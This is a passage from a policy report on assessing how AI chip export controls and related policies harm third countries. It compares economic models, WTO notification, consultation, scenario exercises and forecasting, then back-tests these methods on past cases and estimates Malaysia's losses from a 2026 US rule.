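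In 2022, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers simulated a split of the world economy into a Western and an Eastern bloc. In their simulation, some regions lost as much as 12% of their welfare, and poorer regions lost most. The losses were much smaller without the assumption that countries learn from the goods they import. Economists have not settled how much learning crosses borders, even for chip factories. Goldberg and colleagues halved their estimate of the learning rate in those factories within four months.

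Standard models also assume that many companies compete and that prices therefore follow costs, which describes the AI chip market poorly. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and a new rule adds $500 to that cost. With competition, the price would rise by about $500. A single dominant seller's price increase would depend on how buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises. It might be $250 with a straight-line demand curve, or $3,000 with constant elasticity. A modeller who knew every cost exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of twelve by assuming the wrong demand curve.

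Sellers may also ration chips by making buyers wait. Suppose exports to China take 2% of the world's AI chips in a year when factories are full. If prices rose until demand matched supply, buyers elsewhere would lose about 2% of their supply on average. But the January 2026 rule protects customers in the United States, who have been getting about 72% of new computing power. If China had been getting 10%, the full 2% would have to come from the remaining 18%, so buyers in other countries would lose a ninth of their supply. The single-market formula would not capture this loss, because the price might not change.

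A modeller can convert a wait into an equivalent tariff. The Malaysian company that lost 6 million dollars in revenue while waiting six months for 1,000 chips might have paid 30 million dollars for them. If the chips become obsolete on the same date whenever they arrive, the wait costs about as much as a 20% tariff. But before the rule takes effect, the modeller has to guess how long the wait will be, and a refused licence has no obvious tariff equivalent.

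Rapid technical change makes a model's base year outdated. In 2021, Johor had about 10 megawatts of datacentres, so a model calibrated to that year would have almost no industry there to expand or shrink. Elasticities also change with time. Kehoe and colleagues warn against using responses to short-lived events to predict the effects of lasting reforms, because responses to lasting reforms are usually larger. A buyer of AI chips may have no alternative this year but several in five years.

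The models group industries too broadly to predict the effects of chip controls. The version of GTAP that Kehoe and colleagues tested had 57 industries, one of which covered electronic equipment of every kind. If AI chips are 5% of a country's electronics imports and a licence rule doubles their price, a modeller might enter a 5% price increase for all electronics imports. The model would then predict slightly more expensive phones and radios. In reality, a datacentre might close while phone and radio prices hardly change.

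Effects on cloud computing are even harder to predict, because much of it never appears in trade data. When servers arrive in Malaysia, customs officers record an import by Malaysia, even if the people who use them are in Shanghai or Jakarta. If a Brazilian hospital rents computing power from an American company's subsidiary in São Paulo, statisticians count a sale within Brazil. If it rents from a datacentre in Virginia, they usually record the payment under a broad category for computer services, and the bill may come from a third country. Such data are of little use in a gravity model. Kehoe tested forecasts of NAFTA's effects afterwards, but researchers would struggle to do the same for cloud computing, because nobody would have recorded how much computing power the hospital lost.

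## What can consultation and scenario exercises find that models miss?

Consultation and scenario exercises can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in a model, though they seldom produce a reliable figure for the loss. A government can ask the people affected, hear from other governments before it acts, or test a policy in an exercise where participants play the countries concerned. A Brazilian hospital that rents computing power, for example, knows how long it has been waiting for access, even if no trade statistics record the delay.

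### Notifying draft rules to the WTO

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that drafts a technical rule for a product must notify other members if the rule departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. Other governments normally get 60 days to comment. Companies can comment through a national enquiry point, and Estonian companies have 40 days to do so, according to EVS's *TBT notifications*. If comments don't settle the matter, a government can raise a "specific trade concern" in a committee that meets about three times a year. In an emergency, a government can adopt the rule first and notify other members immediately afterwards.

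Such complaints sometimes change a rule, as groundnut exporters' objections to the EU's aflatoxin limit did under a similar WTO procedure for food safety. They had less effect on the AI Act. The EU notified the WTO of its draft in November 2021, almost seven months after proposing it. In March 2022, China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to drop a power to inspect source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's and that authorities would have to give reasons for inspecting code. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, found that China later stopped asking for a new definition, but that the final law's definition was still broad. In its replies, the EU explained the law to China and the other WTO members but did not adopt their suggestions.

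WTO members had sent more than 61,000 technical notifications and raised 886 concerns by late 2025. Lachmann examined 47 concerns about digital products. The United States took part in raising 25 of them, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17, while smaller developing countries hardly took part at all. One likely reason is the workload, since members have sent about 14 notifications per working day since mid-2012, when the total was about 15,000. A trade ministry with two officials working on the subject can't study them all, although a free alert service lets it filter them by product.

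Some concerns don't lead to any change in policy. Between 2017 and November 2025, WTO members raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times, and Lachmann found no sign that China was willing to change either. China did abandon another cybersecurity measure, but perhaps not because of the complaints. In a separate WTO council for trade in goods, members reported that close to half of their concerns were at least partly resolved, but that share doesn't show how many would have been resolved anyway.

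The procedure also does not cover most of the policies in this report. A chip export licence is not a technical rule, because it does not set requirements for the chip itself. Data localisation mostly affects services, and governments have to report new laws on services only once a year, and only in sectors they have agreed to open. The Kenyan payroll company might therefore hear of a storage rule only after it becomes law.

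### What the security exception removes

WTO rules generally forbid governments from restricting exports through quotas or licences, which is why Japan lost the 1988 case over memory chips. Governments must also report any such restrictions to a committee, normally within six months of introducing them. Malaysia reported its permit rule for AI chips on 17 July 2026, a year after the rule began, according to a WTO database entry (2026). The entry's field for affected trading partners is blank, so a Thai official would learn almost nothing from it about how the rule might harm Thailand.

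Malaysia justified the permits partly under GATT's security exception, Article XXI. The exception lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as trade that supplies a military or an emergency in international relations. The government can also withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to those interests.

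In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that judges can check whether an emergency exists and whether a government is acting in good faith. The United States rejects that view. When China complained about the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge security matters, and the complaint has not led to a ruling. Even a ruling might change little, because a government that loses can block the result by appealing to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

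The national security exception does not prevent discussion. Lachmann describes how India argued that its rules were outside the technical barriers agreement because they served national security. The United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of technical rules, so a rule with that aim is still covered. Malaysia could likewise ask in a WTO committee how long American chip licences will take, though it would have little prospect of a judgment if it were unhappy with the answer.

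### Harm that physically crosses a border

Neighbouring countries have stronger rights when the harm is environmental. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a large project that could significantly harm another party's environment must notify that country no later than it informs its own public. If the neighbour wants to take part, it receives the environmental study, its residents can comment, and the two governments consult. The planning government must then take the comments into account and send the neighbour its decision with reasons. The convention has 45 parties, nearly all of them European. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

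The consultation on Nord Stream, a gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea, began in November 2006 and involved all nine countries around the sea. The last permit came in February 2010. In 2008, after objections in Sweden, the company dropped a planned service platform near the island of Gotland, though it also gave engineering reasons.

If a government fails to notify its neighbour, the neighbour can ask for an expert inquiry. Romania did so in 2004, when Ukraine was digging a shipping canal in the Danube delta. The experts concluded in July 2006 that the canal would probably cause significant harm across the border, but by then ships had been using it for almost two years.

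The convention's list of projects leaves out datacentres but includes power stations that produce at least 300 megawatts of heat. At 40% efficiency, that is 120 megawatts of electricity, so a gas plant for one large AI datacentre could qualify. A neighbouring country could then object to air pollution crossing the border. But the convention excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature", so neither carbon dioxide alone nor a longer wait for turbines would trigger it.

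Countries outside the convention have a similar but vaguer duty under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over a mill on the river they share. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that states must assess a project beforehand if it risks significant environmental harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved the mill was polluting the river unlawfully. The mill had been running since 2007 and stayed open. The court also found no legal duty to consult the people living nearby.

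In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the same court said that the duty to prevent significant harm covers greenhouse gas emissions, including those of private companies. It added that a state may break international law by subsidising fossil fuels or failing to regulate emissions. A government that pays for a coal plant to power datacentres might therefore have to defend the decision. But the opinion is not binding, and a country seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct link between another state's conduct and its own losses. Bangladesh, for example, would find it very hard to trace a farmer's flooded field to one datacentre.

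### Studies of trade deals and economic policies

Since 1999 the European Commission has hired consultants to study major trade deals while it negotiates them. In these studies, called sustainability impact assessments, the consultants model the deal's economic effects, interview businesses, unions and campaigners on both sides, and publish drafts for comment. The Commission then responds to their recommendations. Consultation can add local detail that a model lacks. When a model predicts how much more beef Brazil would export under a deal, for example, people who live near the ranches may know whose forest the ranchers would clear.

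The European Commission's impact studies of trade deals often take more than a year. The EU and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that includes Brazil, announced a deal in June 2019, but the consultants did not finish their study of it until December 2020. In 2021 the European Ombudsman found that the Commission's failure to complete the study in time was maladministration. Negotiators later added commitments on deforestation, but opposition from France and other member states explains this better than the study does. A chip subsidy or an export control would not lead to such a study, because it is not a trade deal.

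The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried a form of consultation closer to what third countries need. From 2011 to 2015 it published yearly spillover reports on how policies in China, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States affected other countries. For the first reports, IMF staff asked officials in other countries which of these policies worried them. The staff then used models to study those worries and discussed the results with the governments responsible.

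After 2015 the IMF stopped publishing the reports separately and moved the work into its *World Economic Outlook* and its regular reviews of each country. Under a 2012 decision, staff can raise a policy's effects abroad in those reviews, but the government does not have to change the policy. There is no well-known case of one of the five changing a policy because of a spillover report. The reports mostly covered interest rates, budgets and banks, but someone could use the same method for a chip rule by asking Malaysian and Brazilian officials what they fear from it and then estimating those effects.

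### Rehearsing a policy

Models usually assume that other governments either don't respond to a policy or follow a fixed rule. In a role-playing exercise, a ministry or research institute describes a situation, assigns each team the aims of a government or company, and lets the teams negotiate for a few hours or days.

Kesten Green tested how well role-playing predicts decisions in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). He gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and a short list of possible outcomes for each. People who acted out the roles arrived at the real outcome 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37% of the time, and people using their unaided judgement 28%.

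Imagining the other side's view helps much less than acting it out. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Scott Armstrong asked students at a naval postgraduate school to put themselves in each side's place in nine conflicts. The students predicted 31% of the decisions correctly, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts got 60% right. An official in Washington may therefore learn little by trying to think like a Malaysian minister, but could learn more by acting out the dispute with a few colleagues.

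Nine conflicts are a small sample, and the same researchers ran most of the tests. Choosing among a few listed outcomes is also easier than predicting how much a server will cost. Role-playing seems best suited to questions such as whether Indonesian companies would switch to American cloud providers that don't need a licence.

Even when a good exercise exposes weaknesses, the government may not fix them. In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic with more than 900 participants. Exercise Cygnus, as it was called, showed that the country was not ready, particularly in social care. By June 2020, three months into the first Covid lockdown, the government had fully acted on only 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons.

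### Mapping supply chains

Officials can also ask companies who supplies them and how long they could manage without those suppliers. In September 2021, during an earlier chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip makers and buyers such questions, and more than 150 replied. Four months later it reported that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5. If a factory abroad closed for a few weeks, an American plant could therefore have to shut, and nobody could have learned this from chip prices alone. The finding helped the government argue for chip subsidies, though Congress was already working on them.

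A detailed map can also improve a model. *Estimating the Loss of Economic Predictability from Aggregating Firm-Level Production Networks* (Diem et al., 2024) used records of 1.1 million supply links between about 243,000 Hungarian companies. It simulated the same shock twice, once with every company separate and once with companies grouped into industries. The grouped version underestimated the loss of production by up to 37%. Companies in the same industry can have quite different customers, and averaging them hides a company that others can't do without.

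Few governments have records like these, and a map built from one country's records doesn't trace supply chains abroad. Hungarian tax data would show which company imports servers, but not which Taiwanese factory made the chips in them. A map of current suppliers also doesn't show who could replace them.

### Can forecasters or AI systems predict the effects?

Forecasters give probabilities for questions with a clear answer, such as whether Malaysia's server imports will fall by more than 20% within a year of a new rule. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score,

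$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies funded a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that about an hour of training improved scores by roughly 6 to 11%. They also found that the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead from year to year.

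AI systems have caught up quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, its continuing test, while the best AI model it had tested scored 0.101 (lower is better). The trend suggested that AI would draw level in late 2026. A month later, the *AIA Forecaster* technical report (2025) described an AI system that searched the news, combined several forecasts and already matched superforecasters on that test. The system was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so AI may now be at least as good as the best people at questions of this kind.

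Skill at forecasting short-term world events may not carry over to forecasting AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts of datacentre construction made in 2022 could easily have been too low for the same reason.

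Economic effects are even more uncertain. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters predicted how much AI would add to US productivity growth by 2030. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress. Nobody can score those forecasts for several years.

Forecasting a policy's effect also requires forecasting what would happen without it. Suppose forecasters expect 14 billion dollars of datacentre investment in Malaysia next year under the US licence rule, and 20 billion without it. They are predicting that the rule will reduce investment by 6 billion, but only the 14 billion can ever be checked. Someone also has to think of the right question. A forecaster in 1996 could have given a good probability that weak export encryption would endanger Americans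 in 2015, but apparently nobody asked. An AI system can easily suggest thousands of questions, but a good Brier score does not show that it would suggest the one about encryption.

Governments already use forecasts. British officials have had an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, and within about a year 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. There is little public evidence that these forecasts changed any decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on forecasts and OECD scenarios, with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations and covers risks from the most capable AI systems, not the side effects of chip rules.

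### Who gets a voice in AI policy?

All these methods work better if the people affected take part, but in AI policy most countries have not. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. It found that every G7 member had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none (Chesterman, 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*). Fudan University gives the UN's count as 118, about three-fifths of UN members.

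The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, the first binding one, was open to countries outside Europe. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and the other six were high-income countries. None was in Africa or in South-east Asia, where four of the five countries on the new US licence list are.

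The United Nations has since created two bodies with much wider membership. The scientific panel has 40 members, no more than two of them from any one country. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel summarises existing research once a year, without telling governments what to do, and can publish shorter briefs in between.

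The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not tasked with reviewing national policies, but it could summarise research on their effects abroad. Little such research exists. In its first report, in July 2026, the Panel listed the global AI supply chain among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It also called the evidence on whether governance measures work "thin", and it plans a brief on that question. A brief could point researchers towards what third countries need to know.

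A study of chip controls would be awkward for the panel for two reasons. The panel must keep to non-military matters, so a government could argue that controls meant to weaken a rival's army are outside its remit, even if the study was about hospitals. The panel also relies on governments to appoint it and on scientists for its credibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this balance as fragile, and an estimate of how much an American rule harms Malaysia would test it.

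The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A five-minute speech from each would have taken more than 13 hours in total. The main themes in the chairs' summary included unequal access to AI, the need for computing power and skills in developing countries, and human rights. The chairs also noted that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

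Governments at the Dialogue can discuss the economic effects of AI and whether their rules are compatible, so a country could complain there about another's export controls. But unlike in the WTO's technical committee, governments don't have to notify the Dialogue of draft rules or answer complaints. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue's chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Malaysia or Brazil could use those talks to propose that governments estimate the effects of their AI policies abroad, but every UN member, including the United States and China, would be free to refuse.

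## Which methods would have caught the past cases, and what would they say of an AI rule today?

A government that agreed to estimate how its AI policies affect other countries would have to choose a method. One way to compare methods is to back-test them by applying each one to past decisions, using only what people knew at the time, and checking whether it would have given the right answer.

### Making the test fair

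To catch a past case, a method had to cover the channel through which the harm travelled, use data that existed at the time, give an answer before the decision, and be accurate enough to tell a serious harm from a trivial one. The accuracy requirement is lenient. In 1986, officials deciding whether to consult Singapore needed to know that memory chips might cost 20% or 50% more rather than 1% more, but the difference between 20% and 50% mattered little.

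The test uses only information available before the decision. Congress raised the ethanol target in December 2007, so the test excludes Searchinger and colleagues' estimate of the effect on food prices, published two months later. It can include EPA's forecast from earlier in 2007 that the first, smaller mandate would raise corn prices by 8 to 17%.

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a further experiment, asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did little to remove the bias. Below, a method therefore counts as "likely" to have worked only if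 it could have used a warning, precedent or data that already existed.

The choice of cases creates another bias, because most of the six are well known for having gone wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 policies seriously harm bystanders, and that a method gives a warning for 8 of those 10 but also for 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Someone who studied only the harmful policies would conclude that the method works 80% of the time, but only 8 of the 26 warnings an official received, or 31%, would be correct.

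### How the methods compare

The ratings in this table are this report's own judgements. "Likely" means the method would probably have passed all four questions. "Partly" means it would have pointed towards the right answer but missed the size of the harm or some of the people affected. In the aflatoxin case, the right answer is that African groundnut exports would not fall much.

| | Single-market model | Trade model | Notice to affected states | Supply-chain mapping | Scenario exercise |
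|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-chip agreement, 1986 | Partly | Unlikely | Likely | Partly | Partly |
| Encryption export limits, 1992 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partly | Unlikely | Partly |
| Larger ethanol mandate, 2007 | Likely | Likely | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Aflatoxin limits, 1998 | Partly | Unlikely | Partly | Likely | Unlikely |
| Congo minerals law, 2010 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Partly | Likely | Partly |
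| Plastic waste ban, 2017 | Partly | Partly | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

If the United States and Japan had notified other governments of the chip agreement in advance, some would probably have objected, since the European Community complained within about a month of the signing. They could have pointed to March 1982, when an American chip price doubled while Japan was holding back exports. A model of the memory-chip market alone would have predicted higher prices, but not by how much, because nobody yet knew how far Japan would cut output. Trade models of the time mostly grouped memory chips with other electronics. A map of suppliers would have shown that buyers had few alternatives, though not what they would pay. In a scenario exercise, players acting as Japanese chipmakers might have realised that the agreement helped them coordinate.

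The encryption limits did their lasting damage through software design, which neither kind of economic model covers. Foreign governments could have objected that their banks would get weak encryption, but they probably would not have foreseen that the weak modes would endanger Americans in 2015. Web encryption did not exist in 1992, so it could not have been mapped. An exercise in which one team played attackers might have found how to force a computer to use weak encryption, as two researchers did in 1996, but not predicted how long the weak modes would survive.

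Both kinds of model suited the ethanol mandate, because economists had long measured how farmers and buyers respond to grain prices, and EPA's own model already covered foreign crops. The results would still have depended on the amount of ethanol that companies would have made without the law. Mexico could have given a useful warning, since tens of thousands of people there had protested over the price of tortillas in January 2007, but not an estimate of how much of the price rise was due to American ethanol. A map of American corn exports would have missed families who buy corn from elsewhere at the same world price. Players in a scenario exercise might have thought of Brazilian farmers clearing land, but could not have estimated how much land they would clear.

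A trade model forecast that aflatoxin limits would cut African exports by 64%, but later evidence on groundnuts did not support this. A study of the industry would have done better, because exports had been shrinking for decades for other reasons. A single-market model would have needed data on how many African nuts failed the new limits, and test results were scarce. Complaints from exporting countries did get one limit loosened, but those countries had an incentive to exaggerate. Players in a scenario exercise would probably have assumed the worst too.

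Models were no help with the minerals law because much of its harm came through militias. Garrett and Mitchell had studied the trade in 2009 and warned how many Congolese depended on it. This kind of mapping would have caught the lost income, but not the looting. Congo's neighbours could have warned that buyers would avoid them too, but Congo's government suspended mining in September 2010, so it would have represented the miners poorly. In a game, a player acting as a phone maker would soon have seen that buying tin from Indonesia was easier than checking Congolese mines.

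China notified other governments of its plastic waste ban, but those that would receive the waste did not prepare. Asking recycling companies where their containers would go next, or having them act out their response to the ban, would probably have shown where the waste would go, because they remembered that some plastic had gone to South-east Asia when China tightened inspections in 2013. A trade model could have used past shipments, but these were a poor guide to who would take the waste. Thailand received only a tenth of the three main countries' imports in 2016 but took nearly two-fifths of the increase. A single-market model would have shown that millions of tonnes needed a new buyer, but not where that buyer would be.

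Mapping, notice and a single-market model would together have caught five of the six cases, and a small team can do all three quickly. The trade model adds little to them in this test, although it can help identify which countries lose most. But six cases is a very small sample, and the total falls to four if notice of the chip agreement is rated only "partly".

### What a false alarm costs

An African government that believed the aflatoxin forecast might have spent scarce money on laboratories to satisfy European inspectors, even though its groundnut farmers were losing more to drought and plant disease. A false alarm can also make officials less willing to believe the next warning.

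How much a false alarm matters depends on what people do about it. According to the World Bank study that made the forecast, keeping to the looser international standard would have led to about one extra death in the EU every two years. If the EU valued a life at $5 million, the loss would be $2.5 million a year. Africa stood to lose $134 million in income if a fifth of the predicted $670 million in lost exports was income. On those figures, even a 2% chance that the forecast was right would have justified the looser limit, though many people would refuse to trade European lives for African income.

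Acting on a false alarm about chip controls could do far more harm, because a government that exempts a country by mistake may supply a rival's army. But asking that country's hospitals how long they can wait for chips takes little effort, so a weak warning is enough to justify asking.

### Harms that people predicted and accepted

Better forecasting can help only with harms that nobody foresaw. Apparently nobody in the encryption debate expected the weak modes to outlast the rules, and nobody seems to have expected the minerals law to raise infant deaths. Consulting more kinds of people might have helped in both cases.

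In other cases, officials knew about the harm and went ahead. The 1986 agreement was partly meant to raise chip prices in third countries. EPA knew that foreigners would get less American corn, and the European Commission knew that its carbon border levy could hurt Mozambique.

A more accurate model would probably have changed none of these decisions. A rule requiring officials to publish foreigners' losses and explain why they accept them might have changed them, as might a foreign government powerful enough to penalize the country for ignoring those losses. Japan, for example, loosened its controls on chip exports only after the European Community took it to GATT.

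### A trial assessment for Malaysia

The same cheap methods also work for the US chip rule of November 2026. Malaysia is the easiest of the five listed countries to assess because it has the most published figures. Most of these figures came out after the rule, but they largely describe leases and building contracts that already existed, so US officials could have collected the information beforehand.

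Datacentre owners could lose Chinese tenants. The bank Natixis estimates that more than 45% of Malaysia's datacentre capacity is linked to China (Low, 2026, *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). Johor has 2,632 megawatts (MW) in operation, and the credit-rating agency S&P expects some operators there may have to find new customers (Caixin, 2026, *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽*). If Johor is typical of Malaysia, about 1,200 MW of its capacity is linked to China. Natixis believes the rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies would catch almost any AI datacentre. This is plausible, because 760 H200 chips and their servers draw only about 1 MW.

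Builders could lose contracts. Malaysian companies won a record 18.2 billion ringgit (4.4 billion dollars) of datacentre construction work in 2026, according to *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (Tan, 2026). Companies, hospitals and universities without an American parent could also have to wait for chips, but nobody has published how many they buy.

These are low and high estimates of what Malaysians might lose over two years:

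| | Low case | High case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent from existing datacentres | $36 million | $720 million |
| Construction | $110 million | $1,980 million |
| Waiting for chips | $5 million | $310 million |
| **Total** | **about $150 million** | **about $3 billion** |

The rent estimates assume that a datacentre earns 100 dollars per kilowatt per month and that half of any loss falls on Malaysians. In the low case, a tenth of the China-linked space in Johor stands empty for six months. In the high case, half of it is empty for two years. Construction contracts fall by 5% for one year in the low case and by 45% for two years in the high case, and half of the lost money would have been spent on imports. In the low case, 5,000 chips arrive a month late, and in the high case, 50,000 arrive six months late. Each chip would have earned 2 dollars an hour for 70% of the delay. All of these inputs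 are assumptions except the 1,200 MW, the 4.4 billion dollars and the 45%. The table leaves out refused licences, datacentres outside Johor and the cost of checking who owns each customer.

The total is about 4 to 90 dollars per Malaysian. Construction accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the cases, so it would help most to know how many planned datacentres depend on Chinese customers.

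Some evidence points towards the low case. Only 0.7% of the space in Johor's shared datacentres was empty, Caixin reports, so some owners may find new tenants quickly. But if half of the China-linked space emptied at once, owners would need new tenants for more than a fifth of Johor's capacity. Analysts at two Malaysian investment banks, Kenanga and RHB, expected a limited effect on the builders they follow, which work mostly for American companies, Tan writes. The rating agency Fitch was gloomier and expected datacentre investment across Asia-Pacific to slow and become more selective, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026).

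Malaysia could also gain. The rule exempts American cloud companies, which may take over land and power that Chinese-backed projects no longer need. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia has approved datacentres that could draw up to 23,500 MW, but it has secured electricity for only 12,300 MW of planned capacity, according to Kenanga. If electricity limits construction, cancelling a Chinese project may let the next one go ahead. Slower growth would also relieve the grid, since datacentres could use nearly 31% of the country's available energy capacity by 2035, according to Gupta (2026), in *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. And if a Malaysian cloud company loses Chinese customers but keeps its chips, local start-ups may be able to rent them for less.

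Malaysia was approving less datacentre and cloud investment even before the rule, so the counterfactual is not a continuing boom. It approved 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), and 123.5 billion in the first nine months. The third quarter therefore brought only 27.7 billion, 42% less than the average of the previous two quarters, though approvals vary a lot. In July, S&P had already described the industry as being in "reset mode", although it still thought capacity could nearly triple by 2030, according to Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026).

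A separate US plan makes the effect of the chip rule even harder to isolate. In November President Trump announced that he would restrict American companies' datacentre construction abroad. Kenanga estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, Xinhua reports. The plan threatens the same American projects that were supposed to soften the chip rule's impact, so if construction falls in 2027, people could blame either policy.

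### What consultation would have added

The biggest gap in the data is who rents the datacentre capacity. Low writes that Natixis estimates 32% of capacity across Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China if it counts only the owners and tenants it can identify, and 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Malaysia's government tracks all 117 approved datacentre projects, 55 of which are operating, so it could have sent each one a short questionnaire. It could have asked who rents the capacity and how much of it runs shopping or social media recommendations, which the rule exempts.

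Some planned capacity may never have been real. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may sign for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, which can be profitable even after penalties. A US official could have asked Malaysia's main electricity company how much of the contracted power it expected to deliver.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also wanted to ask Washington about licences and services to third parties, and was unsure how the rule would affect companies' financing, according to AsiaOne. Singapore's government was talking to affected companies and to US officials about how local companies could keep "trusted access" to chips, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). If Washington had heard these questions earlier, it could have answered them in the rule, perhaps by promising a decision on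 hospital and university licences within 30 days.

### Objections to assessing effects abroad

Where secrecy matters, officials can still make estimates privately from public figures. Companies were already expecting action on remote access. The law firm Wiley called the November rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, though Morrison Foerster says some of its changes were a surprise. Keeping the list of countries secret until the last moment may have been reasonable, since smugglers could have used a warning to rush shipments through.

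An assessment need not cause much delay. Natixis published its estimates a week after the United States announced the rule. Officials would have needed longer to check them, but they had already been working on the problem of rented chips for some time.

The cost is also small. Five analysts who each cost 200,000 dollars a year could study Malaysia for two weeks for about 38,000 dollars. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of avoiding the low-case loss would be worth 150,000 dollars. American taxpayers would pay for the study, but that benefit would go mostly to Malaysians, so the case for American taxpayers rests more on trade. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told the Commerce Department that about 70% of the US chip industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, and that recent controls have led many of them to turn to non-American suppliers. The association is the industry's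 lobby group, so it has an interest in making that argument.

Foreign companies would certainly lobby. A datacentre owner with Chinese tenants has an incentive to predict severe harm, and some of the companies that reply might be Chinese-owned. Officials can ask for leases and order books instead of opinions, and check them against electricity use. Excluding foreign companies wouldn't end the lobbying, because American companies already lobby. A harder problem is that the foreign companies with the most at stake would dominate the consultation, while phone buyers and small clinics would seldom take part. Officials would have to estimate their losses themselves.

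The objection that an assessment helps rivals is stronger for some information than for other information. China's government can find out which Malaysian datacentres its own companies rent from, so it would learn little from a published total. China could still quote an official American figure when it tries to win Malaysia over. A list of where inspectors think smuggling is easiest, or of the chips a rival most needs, should stay secret. Governments can leave those details out of an estimate of what bystanders lose.

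### What governments have already tried

No government seems to have published a study of how its chip controls harm third countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Commerce Department to review all its past chip restrictions, but the "collateral impact" it wanted included was the impact on American innovation. It also wanted the department to revive an advisory committee on export controls that the Biden administration had promised to restore. The department already has technical committees where company experts can discuss sensitive matters in private. It could consult Malaysian or Brazilian officials confidentially in similar closed meetings.

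Quick screening exists in the Netherlands, where ministries preparing new laws are supposed to check for effects on developing countries. There is little public evidence that this has changed a law. A screen for AI policies could use questions suggested by the six cases:

- Do only a few countries make the restricted product?
- Where will the displaced goods or customers go?
- Will companies find it easier to leave a country than to comply?
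- Will the policy change software or equipment that outlasts it?

Such a screen would flag all the harmful cases above because it was designed with them in mind, so it would need testing on other policies, including harmless ones.

The EU's controls on Covid vaccine exports show that even an emergency rule can protect some bystanders. When the EU began requiring permission for exports in January 2021, it exempted 92 low- and middle-income countries and set an end date, later extended to the end of the year. The Commission also planned to control vaccines crossing from Ireland into Northern Ireland, without first consulting the Irish government. It dropped that plan within hours after the Irish and British governments objected. A quick consultation with Dublin could have prevented the mistake without delaying the rest of the rule.

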